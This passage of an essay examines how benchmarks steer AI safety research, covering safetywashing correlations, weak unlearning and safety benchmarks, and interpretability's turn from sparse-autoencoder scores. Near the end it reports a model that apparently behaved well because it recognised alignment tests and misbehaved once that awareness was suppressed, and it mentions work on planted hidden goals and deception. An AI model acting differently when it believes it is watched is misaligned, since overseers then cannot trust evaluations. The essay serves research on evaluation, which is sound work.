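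The move to language models counts against a simple version of the benchmark explanation, in which researchers mainly want a clean score. Many left images for a problem with a worse score because it involved products that millions of people were using, and they built benchmarks for it afterwards. Work on images continued at the same time, and the older benchmark may have kept some researchers there.

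Clear rules probably made the image problem much more popular than its practical importance justified, once a few memorable pictures had drawn attention to it. It is still unclear how much of that popularity came from prestige and how much from convenience. One way to find out more is to compare adversarial examples with ordinary image damage such as blur and noise, since RobustBench ranks models on both. Robustness to ordinary damage is even easier to score, the datasets are the same, and the damage occurs in real cameras without any attacker. If adversarial examples still attracted far more researchers, a clear score and a ready-made dataset would not be enough to explain their popularity.

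## When a safety benchmark measures something else

Robust accuracy measures roughly what its name suggests, whatever critics thought of the threat from adversarial images. Many other safety benchmarks measure the property they are named after less closely. If reviewers and companies respect such a benchmark, researchers can earn credit for raising the score without making progress on the property.

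### Separating safety from general capability

Ren and colleagues published the best-known study of this problem, "Safetywashing", in the NeurIPS benchmarks track in 2024. The title is their word for presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety. They suspected that a larger model trained on more text would do better on many safety tests even if nobody had tried to make it safer.

To check this, they needed a single number for each model's general ability. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and arranged the scores in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would count for more just because its scores were widely spread. They then calculated the first principal component, which is the set of weights that spreads the models'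 weighted totals as far apart as possible when the squares of the weights add up to 1. The capability score of model i is its weighted total:

capability scoreᵢ = Σ wⱼ × Bᵢⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight on test j. The first component captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant, the first component captured 78.3%.

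The group then compared the capability scores with the scores on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the rankings of the models on two measures. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

### A worked example with five models

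The five models below are invented. The table uses two capability tests in place of the twelve, and its last three columns show safety benchmark scores as percentages.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthful answers | Jailbreaks resisted | Hazardous questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.58 | 35 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.37 | 45 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0.00 | 42 | 30 | 50 |
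| D | 70 | 50 | 0.79 | 60 | 55 | 30 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 2.15 | 70 | 75 | 35 |

With two positively correlated tests, both weights are 1/√2, or about 0.71. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 0.82 below in maths, so its capability score is −0.71 × (1.41 + 0.82), or −1.58.

For n models, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The order by truthfulness matches the order by capability except that B and C change places. The squared differences therefore add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The same calculation gives −0.1 for resisting jailbreaks and −0.9 for missing hazardous questions.

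If these trends continued, the next more capable model would probably be more truthful without special effort, no better at resisting jailbreaks, and more knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. But five models are too few to rely on, because a random ordering would produce a correlation of 0.9 or more in 5 out of 120 cases.

### Which benchmarks tracked capability

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested correlated highly with capability. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. The table gives some of the study's results for chat models.

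| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Expert scientific knowledge, for research on scalable oversight | 0.78 |
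| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups of people | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusal under attack | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Willingness to disagree with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Safety benchmarks in the same research area can differ widely in how closely they track ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-A and a standard attack that makes small changes to images both count as tests of adversarial robustness. Scores on ImageNet-A, which consists of natural photographs that are difficult for models, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to the attack had a correlation of −0.42. A researcher who chose ImageNet-A would therefore mostly have been working on image recognition.

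Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, shows how the choice of formula can cause the problem. One common measure is the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a model that always reports confidence c and is right a share a of the time, it comes to

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of the calibration error and a term that depends only on accuracy. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time has perfect calibration and a score of 0.24. A model that is 80% confident and right 95% of the time has worse calibration but a much better score, 0.07. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

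Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, had helped create several of the benchmarks it evaluated. Two of these, WMDP and HarmBench, did well by the study's standard, but a third, ETHICS, did badly, so the results did not uniformly favor his own work.

### The advice to researchers and the objections to it

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. They want the makers of new safety benchmarks to report how scores correlate with capability, and to look for properties that don't rise with capability. They think the most useful techniques make a safety property start to improve with scale, since researchers could then move on to other problems.

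"Safetywashing" blames incentives as well as poor measurement. Work by a famous safety researcher or a company's safety team tends to count as safety research whatever it contains. Companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants have a reason to describe capabilities research as safety research. This account is plausible, but the correlations between safety benchmark scores and general capability are not evidence for it, because a benchmark can track capability without anyone intending to mislead.

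An obvious objection is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves as models become more capable. A medical chatbot that makes fewer factual errors will harm fewer patients, whatever caused the improvement. The study is mostly compatible with this point. It argues that if larger models will become more truthful anyway, an additional safety researcher can do more good working on other problems.

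A correlation between rankings is not enough to support that conclusion. It shows that more capable models do better, but not how well the best ones do or how fast their remaining errors will disappear. In the example, Model E has the highest score for truthfulness and still gets 30% of the questions wrong. If companies sell models long before the errors are gone, research on truthfulness may be worthwhile in the meantime.

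The group summarised the study in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, where a reader raised a different problem. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a benchmark could correlate with capability even if the safety training caused the improvement. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's negative correlation could become positive. A co-author of the study agreed that the correlations might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for guessing which problems will persist. The post notes that TruthfulQA was less correlated with capability among weaker models, and predicts that sycophancy will also become more correlated with capability as models improve.

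A benchmark that tracks capability can still be useful for comparing two training methods on the same model. But Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow rules about how to use a benchmark once it becomes popular. Early work on damaged images used measures that adjusted for a model's ordinary accuracy, and later papers gradually stopped using them. The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions meant only as a control. Scores on these questions correlate with capability at 0.77, but Google DeepMind reported them as evidence of safety.

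A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with it. The advice also applies only to benchmarks on which researchers try to raise the score. The forum post explicitly excludes diagnostic tests such as Cybench, which check whether a model has reached some level of ability.

### Evidence from newer models

Ren and colleagues tested open models from 2024 and earlier. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that ranked models reliably. They then applied two checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same property should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different properties should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity).

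Safety benchmarks did poorly on the first check. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same property was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. The gap was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 released later, so the problem persists in newer models. A low correlation may not always mean the tests are faulty. Bias, for example, can take many forms, and a model might avoid one but not another.

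Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to benchmarks for other safety properties, as the earlier study would suggest. The average difference was only 0.04, or 0.06 among the newer models. The result supports the suspicion that safety tests partly measure capability, but a difference that small could hardly mislead anyone about a typical benchmark.

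Some individual benchmarks were more clearly misnamed. BBQ's accuracy score is supposed to measure bias, but it behaved more like a reasoning test. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score was still the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer can therefore earn a better reputation for fairness by improving its model's reasoning.

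Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if both used a language model as the judge than if both claimed to measure the same property. Someone who improves a model's results on several benchmarks scored this way may therefore have found a style of answer that language-model judges score highly.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

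F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe without reading it gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A leaderboard based on F1 would therefore rank them below that program. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records avoids the problem, because the program would then score 0.5.

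The link between capability and safety varied with the safety measure. Among models from 2024 and 2025, more capable models were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44), while capability had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When Wang and colleagues added newer models, these figures changed to −0.16 and 0.34, though both changes could be due to chance. Small samples had already proved unreliable in their work. Two of the benchmarks had seemed to conflict among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, also found little correlation between general quality and safety (about 0.10).

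Refusing harmful requests is among the easiest safety behaviours to score, but even refusal may not be a single property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that the results reflected three separate abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench alone and found that a single tendency could not explain the models' responses. The HELM Safety ranking combines several benchmarks, averaging five into one number. A researcher trying to improve refusal in general may therefore improve only the kind that a particular benchmark tests.

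### What unlearning benchmarks test

Unlearning is a younger field than adversarial robustness, and its researchers settled quickly on a few benchmarks. Most use a "forget set" of questions to test whether a model has lost certain knowledge and a "retain set" to test whether it has kept everything else.

TOFU, released in 2024, trains a language model on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors, with 20 pairs for each. Researchers then try to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors without worsening its answers about the others. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them from other training data.

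WMDP, from the same year, uses multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone plan an attack. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25% by guessing, while its results on ordinary questions in related subjects should hardly change. But a model that still has the knowledge can also score low by refusing to answer. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 1,000 WMDP questions, the model refused 666, and the scoring counted every refusal as wrong.

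Thaker, Hu and colleagues, in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, counted how often researchers used unlearning benchmarks in 72 papers from 2024, taken from a public list of work on unlearning in language models. TOFU and WMDP appeared in 31% of the papers, and the five most common benchmarks in almost half. The papers that used at least one of those five received over 80% of the citations to the whole group, so they averaged at least four times as many citations as the rest.

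That is a large difference in credit, but the benchmarks may not have caused it. The list might include the papers that introduced TOFU and WMDP, which anyone who uses the benchmarks has to cite. Better-known research groups may also be more likely to use the standard tests. All 72 papers come from the year TOFU and WMDP appeared, so the count cannot show whether more people took up unlearning after their release. The count is better evidence that benchmarks shaped how unlearning researchers defined success.

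### Small changes that brought back forgotten knowledge

Thaker and colleagues then tested whether models that passed the benchmarks had really forgotten anything. They asked only ordinary, coherent questions on the benchmark's subject and in its language. They did not use a program to search for weaknesses or add strings of strange characters, as someone trying to break the model might.

Their most damaging changes linked the knowledge to be forgotten with the knowledge to be kept. Suppose a model must forget the author Ana and remember the author Ben. If every test question concerns only one of them, an unlearning method can pass by recognising questions about Ana and spoiling the answers. But when a question concerns both, the model may reveal what it retains about Ana or fail to answer the part about Ben. Thaker and colleagues found both failures in methods that had been reported as successful.

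They also found that researchers could easily fit a method to the test. WMDP aims to remove a broad kind of knowledge, and in such cases the test questions may be the only definition of what the model should forget. Without a separate hidden set of questions, a researcher who improves the score may have removed little more than the answers to the test questions.

The papers that introduced these benchmarks had warned about such problems. The WMDP paper said that testing on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that did so anyway. Such warnings apparently do little to prevent this once reviewers accept the score as evidence.

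Thaker and colleagues recommend tests that more closely match practical uses, and methods that researchers can mathematically prove work. The second recommendation is hard to carry out because existing methods with such guarantees are mostly too slow for large language models. Researchers who took the advice would probably publish less at first, which is a serious drawback for a student.

### Why the stricter tests are inconclusive

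Other researchers tried to expose retained knowledge with stronger attacks. In one experiment on WMDP's biology questions, unlearning reduced a model's accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%. Further training on only five examples from the retain set restored accuracy to 62.4%, suggesting that the model had retained the knowledge.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that such attacks can also put information into a model. They turned TOFU into a multiple-choice test and trained a model on some of the questions. The model was released before TOFU, so it had no knowledge of TOFU to recover. Its accuracy still rose on questions about fictional people who were not in its training examples. TOFU's questions evidently contain patterns that help a model guess the answers, and an evaluator could mistake this guessing for recovered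 memory.

Attacks through the prompt raise a similar doubt. One method searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes a model answer the forbidden questions. With about 32,000 possible tokens, the string can carry up to

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

At two bits each, the correct answers to 55% of WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions amount to 1,300 × 0.55 × 2, or about 1,430 bits. The string could in principle contain these answers, but the attackers optimised it on fewer than ten examples, which could hardly have supplied the answers to hundreds of other questions.

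Feng and colleagues also overtrained a copy of a small model on the WMDP biology questions and used that copy to find an effective string. When they added the string to the prompts of the original model, which had not undergone unlearning, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Since a prompt can raise accuracy without any prior unlearning, a rise after unlearning does not prove that the unlearning failed, whether the string supplied information or only helped the model use what it knew.

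Format also affected the results. Retraining brought knowledge back faster when its examples had the same format as the data used for unlearning. The prompt attack nearly restored a model's accuracy when the model had to pick a letter, but hardly helped when the test scored the full text of each answer. Existing scores may therefore make unlearning look better or worse than it is. Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators add as little information as possible during a test and test the kinds of use they expect in practice, including open-ended writing.

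Because of this uncertainty, researchers choosing a problem can earn credit for an unlearning method that scores well on the original benchmark, or for an attack that reverses that score, without establishing whether the model has forgotten anything.

### One label for several problems

Part of the confusion comes from the word itself. In a position paper at ICML 2026, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out that researchers use it for protecting privacy, refusing dangerous requests, suppressing copyrighted text and correcting outdated facts. In symbols, the original goal of matching a model that never saw the data is

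distance(unlearned model, model retrained without the data) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. Many papers on language models claim something like this but test only whether the model produces certain outputs.

Suppose a model learned general mathematical skill from a set of worked examples, and its developer now has to remove the examples' influence. Training the model not to repeat the examples would leave the skill intact. But a model retrained without them would lack the skill, so the first model has not unlearned the examples in the original sense, even if it never repeats one.

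Yoon and colleagues want researchers to use "unlearning" only for matching a model retrained without the data, and to describe work on outputs as suppression or refusal. They accept that retraining is expensive and that nobody can check the match directly, but they do not think this excuses using the word more loosely. They suggest comparing methods with a retrained model or a clearly stated substitute, and checking for leftover influence by rewording questions or training the model further on unrelated data.

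Giving suppression and true removal the same label and the same score probably favours suppression, the easier problem, because a researcher with limited time has little reason to attempt removal. But safety may not require true removal. A developer worried about biological weapons mainly needs to know that an attacker cannot extract the information, and suppression would be enough if it withstood every realistic attack. Renaming the field would make its goals clearer, but researchers would still need a trustworthy test of whether suppression withstands attack.

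### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses across the field. They collected 210 benchmarks intended to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and coded by hand which risks each one covered, how it calculated a score, and how it connected that score to real-world harm. They describe their counts as rough trends because the coding involved judgement.

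They sorted the risks by whether people are aware of them and how well they understand them.

| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised and well understood | Bias, or jailbreaks from a fixed list | 170 |
| Recognised but poorly understood | New kinds of jailbreak found by automated search | 33 |
| Documented elsewhere but neglected in safety testing | Failure in conditions unlike those in training | 5 |
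| Unforeseen | Herd behaviour among several AI agents | 2 |

Some imbalance is inevitable, because a fixed test can hardly cover failures that its writers did not foresee. The third category also looks smaller than it should, because researchers have studied changing conditions for years without calling it safety research. Still, if benchmarks are an important source of credit, these figures suggest that people who look for unfamiliar dangers will have fewer chances to earn it.

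In 79% of the 210 benchmarks, the main or only result was the share of tests a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Most (68%) tested a single exchange with the model, although people often talk to chatbots at length. Only 34% stated clearly which risks they left out.

The review makes ten recommendations. Several concern clearer reporting, such as listing a benchmark's blind spots, defining the harm it measures, giving the uncertainty of its results, and recording the exact version of every model and prompt. Others would require designers to do new research, such as searching for failures they did not anticipate, borrowing known problems from the rest of machine learning, justifying their scales of severity, and consulting people who might be harmed. Under one proposal, outsiders could submit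 newly discovered failures to a benchmark and receive credit once its maintainers had checked them. This would give researchers a reason to look beyond the existing questions as well as to improve the score on them.

The review also recommends adjusting scores for how often people make each kind of request:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In the review's example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. The formula therefore gives about 1 failure per 100,000 requests for self-harm and 900 for sexual content. The review gives about 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs. These frequencies don't measure harm, since one bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage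 than many unwanted sexual ones.

To show that the advice is practical, Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. After adjusting for use and severity, the researchers estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's model was about 14 times as great, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate could help a health agency decide where to act first, but it is ill-suited to a leaderboard because a company could improve its position by losing customers.

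## Interpretability and the influence of mentors, laboratories and funders

Interpretability became the largest safety area at the main conferences, although for most of the time it was growing it had no benchmark as widely accepted as TOFU and WMDP are in unlearning. This shows that an area can grow quickly without a respected benchmark, though having one may still attract researchers.

Most of the testimony about why people went into interpretability concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the steps by which a network turns an input into an output. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says this branch grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

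### Why researchers took it up

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 how he came to the field. He had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable, and found this depressing. Then he came across work by Chris Olah, later his boss at Anthropic, who had found individual neurons in image models that responded to curves, or to all kinds of pictures connected with Donald Trump. Nanda went on to study a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. The network had come up with a method based on trigonometry, which uses rules such as

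cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

to turn addition into a combination of waves. Nobody had designed it to do this.

Like the first adversarial images, such results attract attention because they are surprising and elegant. Nanda says many people in the field share his taste for elegant ideas. He calls the subject "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people find hard to leave alone.

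Interpretability is also easy to start on. Beginners can work through free coding tutorials and run small experiments in a free online notebook, and they soon see whether an idea works. Nanda thinks the teaching materials are better than those for newer areas such as AI control, and partly for that reason he expects interpretability to attract more than its share of newcomers. In the model by Bergstrom and colleagues, good tutorials would make a race easier to enter, just as a ready-made dataset does. Interpretability therefore had much of the convenience of a benchmarked problem without the leaderboard. Its growth suggests that convenience may also explain some of what looks like the effect of prestige in other areas.

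Laboratories added to this convenience by giving away tools. Google DeepMind, for example, released Gemma Scope, a collection of trained sparse autoencoders. These split a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) into features that people can try to interpret. Training sparse autoencoders is expensive, so the release made one style of research much cheaper for outsiders.

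Many researchers also thought interpretability was important. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked which research would most reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer, with six in favour and two against. Evan Hubinger argued that researchers could not reliably rule out deception in a model without looking inside it. Ajeya Cotra thought testing models from the outside deserved more of the effort, because it might achieve up to 85% of what was needed, while interpretability might achieve 100% but had made little progress. The sample was small and not random, and it included Nanda, but the answers suggest that people may choose a popular topic because they believe in it.

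Shared lists of problems can help a field coordinate without a benchmark score. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several universities and smaller organisations. A student who picks a problem from such a list can expect well-known people to care about the answer. This list first appeared as a preprint in January 2025, too late to have caused most of the field's earlier growth.

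### How mentors and funders allocate places

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with safety mentors, has published useful data on how people come to work on a topic. It chooses the mentors first, and they then choose the "scholars" they will work with. According to its retrospective on winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants, and 52% of their final presentations featured interpretability.

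According to MATS, about a fifth of final projects the previous summer had involved mechanistic interpretability, and a third had involved evaluations or demonstrations. The categories differ, so the increase in interpretability may be smaller than it looks. Readers debated whether even the summer figures were inflated by "Goodharting", or pursuing a measure at the expense of the goal behind it. One guessed that without it the shares would have been half as large or less. Another thought the figures reasonable, given the value of the work and the advantages of testing ideas on real systems. In the same discussion, MATS said it had turned away only about two of the people who offered to mentor. The mix of topics therefore depended mainly on who had volunteered. If many established researchers work on interpretability, such a programme will train more interpretability researchers, some of whom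 may become mentors themselves.

The organisers had about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, and they worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the whole field. They planned to reduce interpretability's dominance and appoint an advisory board.

A year later, MATS had far more choice. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors requested 223 scholars in total, and MATS expected to have room for 80. Twelve advisers rated the mentors whose fields they felt able to judge. MATS generally accepted mentors who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and added some who averaged between 5 and 7 for variety. It accepted a smaller share of the applicants who worked on interpretability than of those who worked on evaluations, oversight and control. The shift was smaller among scholars than among mentors, because accepted interpretability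 mentors received somewhat more scholars each than governance mentors did.

Here a small group changed what newcomers were likely to work on without using a benchmark. Funders also had some influence. The number of places depended on how much money MATS could raise, which MATS says depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for that round's mentors. Its advisers also included people from grantmaking organisations. A funder can therefore favour a subject without publishing a call for proposals on it.

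The number of scholars who changed topic because of the programme is harder to estimate. At the start of the winter 2023–24 round, 24% of scholars said that without MATS they would probably have done alignment research on their own, 13% said they would have done it with another mentor, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment. MATS evidently brought some people into safety, but applicants chose which mentors to apply to, so many of those who studied interpretability probably already wanted to study it.

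Most of the safety papers at the large conferences have no visible tie to the specialist organisations, so mentors and fellowships also can't directly explain them. Their authors may have followed the same laboratories' work from a distance, or had reasons that nobody has studied.

### Standing on forums and standing at conferences

In 2024, 72 former scholars, 46% of those from the first four rounds, answered a survey by MATS. Of these, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, 82% said the same of their fellow scholars, and 63% had met a research collaborator there. People who had a bad experience may have been less likely to reply, but the answers suggest why a researcher might stay in the area where their friends and collaborators work.

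About 45% of former scholars had published on LessWrong, a discussion forum where readers vote on posts, making it their most common venue. A forum post can bring comments from leading researchers within days, and it doesn't need to beat anyone else's benchmark score. Two of McLean's interviewees complained that much safety research appears only on such forums and gets less peer review as a result. One former scholar did not want to "produce the writeup, get some LW upvotes" and then see the result forgotten.

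A reputation on forums did not replace conference publication. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. A mentor may therefore introduce a student to a question that has no benchmark, even though the student may later have to present the answer to reviewers who want a benchmark.

Wiblin reports that Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom were working at major AI companies. Nanda selected his students carefully, so they might have found such jobs anyway, but other students could still reasonably see interpretability as a promising route to those jobs.

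### The score inside sparse autoencoder research

Interpretability as a whole had no dominant benchmark, but one of its most popular methods did have a standard score. A sparse autoencoder takes a model's activations at some point, written as a list of numbers x, and approximates them by adding up a few features from a very large collection:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. For any given input, most of the fᵢ should be zero. A typical training rule tries to minimise

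‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how badly the features reconstruct the activations, and the second penalises using too many of them. If λ is 0.1, an autoencoder with a squared error of 4 and a total activity of 10 scores 5, and so does one with an error of 2 and an activity of 30. Researchers plotted this trade-off and tried to improve on the best results so far. The formula doesn't measure whether a person can understand the features or use them for anything.

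Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda's team in December 2025, describes the consequences for the team's work on sparse autoencoders. The team hoped the method would give a readable version of any activation, but learned little about whether this was possible in the first six months after Anthropic's influential paper on it. The team thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had tested the method on concrete tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled the reasoning of early 2024 as "this is a number and we can try to do better on this".

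This is some of the most direct evidence that a score can guide researchers' daily work even when they suspect it is a poor measure. It also makes interpretability a weaker counterexample, because although Anthropic's paper and the hope of a breakthrough seem to have drawn the team to the method, the score then influenced what they did with it. Nanda doesn't mention any prestige from having the best score. He describes an attraction closer to the quick feedback that Liberman compared to gambling.

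### What happened when shared tests arrived

By early 2025, researchers were building tests that compared interpretability methods with simpler alternatives. Wu and colleagues' AxBench tested whether a method could detect a given concept in a model's activations and whether it could steer the model to write about that concept. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both, and asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best.

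SAEBench scored sparse autoencoders on a range of tasks, including unlearning, as well as on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. Doing better on the trade-off did not reliably improve results on the practical tasks. One newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, scored slightly worse on the trade-off but kept features separate much better. Such a design would have had less chance of recognition when researchers focused on the trade-off alone.

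The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) tested two narrower abilities: whether a method could find the parts of a model responsible for a task, and whether it could find where the model stores a particular intermediate quantity. On the second test, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's own neurons.

Google DeepMind's team meanwhile ran a practical test of its own. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including requests hidden inside jailbreaks. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of the activations and raises an alarm if it is high enough:

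w · x + c > 0

The researchers expected a probe that used only a few readable features to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless examples combined alarming text with a harmless request, such as one for a list of synonyms.

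The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe limited to a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on examples like those in training but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

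Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The team corrected this before the comparison. Smith and colleagues point out that the correction may have helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned the formatting.

In March 2025 the team announced that it would do less basic research on sparse autoencoders, and suggested that the field had somewhat over-invested in them. It would instead study models with deliberately planted deception, among other things. The probing results alone would not have persuaded the team, which also cited disappointing results from three other projects, on probing, unlearning and steering (AxBench). The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark came out the following month, so it played no part in the decision.

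The work on probing was not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also worked on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks. In a commentary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". The negative result is more believable because the researchers had hoped for the opposite.

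Shared tests helped change one important team's direction, apparently because the team took the results as evidence about whether its work was useful. The results led it away from a method on which it had spent much of a year. Benchmark prestige would instead have drawn the team towards the tested problem in search of credit.

There is less evidence that the wider field followed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives a rough estimate that by late 2025 the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were doing "pragmatic" interpretability of the kind that Google DeepMind now favours, but there is no earlier figure for comparison. Research on sparse autoencoders also continued, though some of it began to question the method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at ICML 2026, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three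 recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data, so an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations from the wrong features.

### Whether interpretability needs a score

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now wants interpretability researchers to check their work against "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for a goal nobody can yet test. For example, one group at Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other teams to discover it. A team using sparse autoencoders finished first, although searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Nanda's team considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering something unexpected but worse than simple methods when researchers already know what they are looking for, so how useful they appear depends on the task.

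The team warns that proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that flags only cases where a model writes "I should lie now" might get an excellent score and miss every more careful deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the new approach, goes further and argues that a field cannot pursue understanding and measurable control at the same time, because "the metric one eats the other".

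Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic instead explores a model until it finds something interesting, and uses a measurable task mainly to check the finding at the end. Before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. To see how the model would act if it believed the situation was real, Lindsey's team took the difference between its activations for two contrasting prompts and used that to suppress its awareness of the test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

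This project began with curiosity, and a target score could have misdirected it. If the researchers had aimed for a high rate of misbehaviour, they could have produced misbehaviour that had nothing to do with awareness of tests. Google DeepMind accepts that Lindsey's approach has worked very well, but attributes some of its success to good judgement and early access to new models. An outside researcher who has neither may need a score more, both to notice mistakes and to convince other people.

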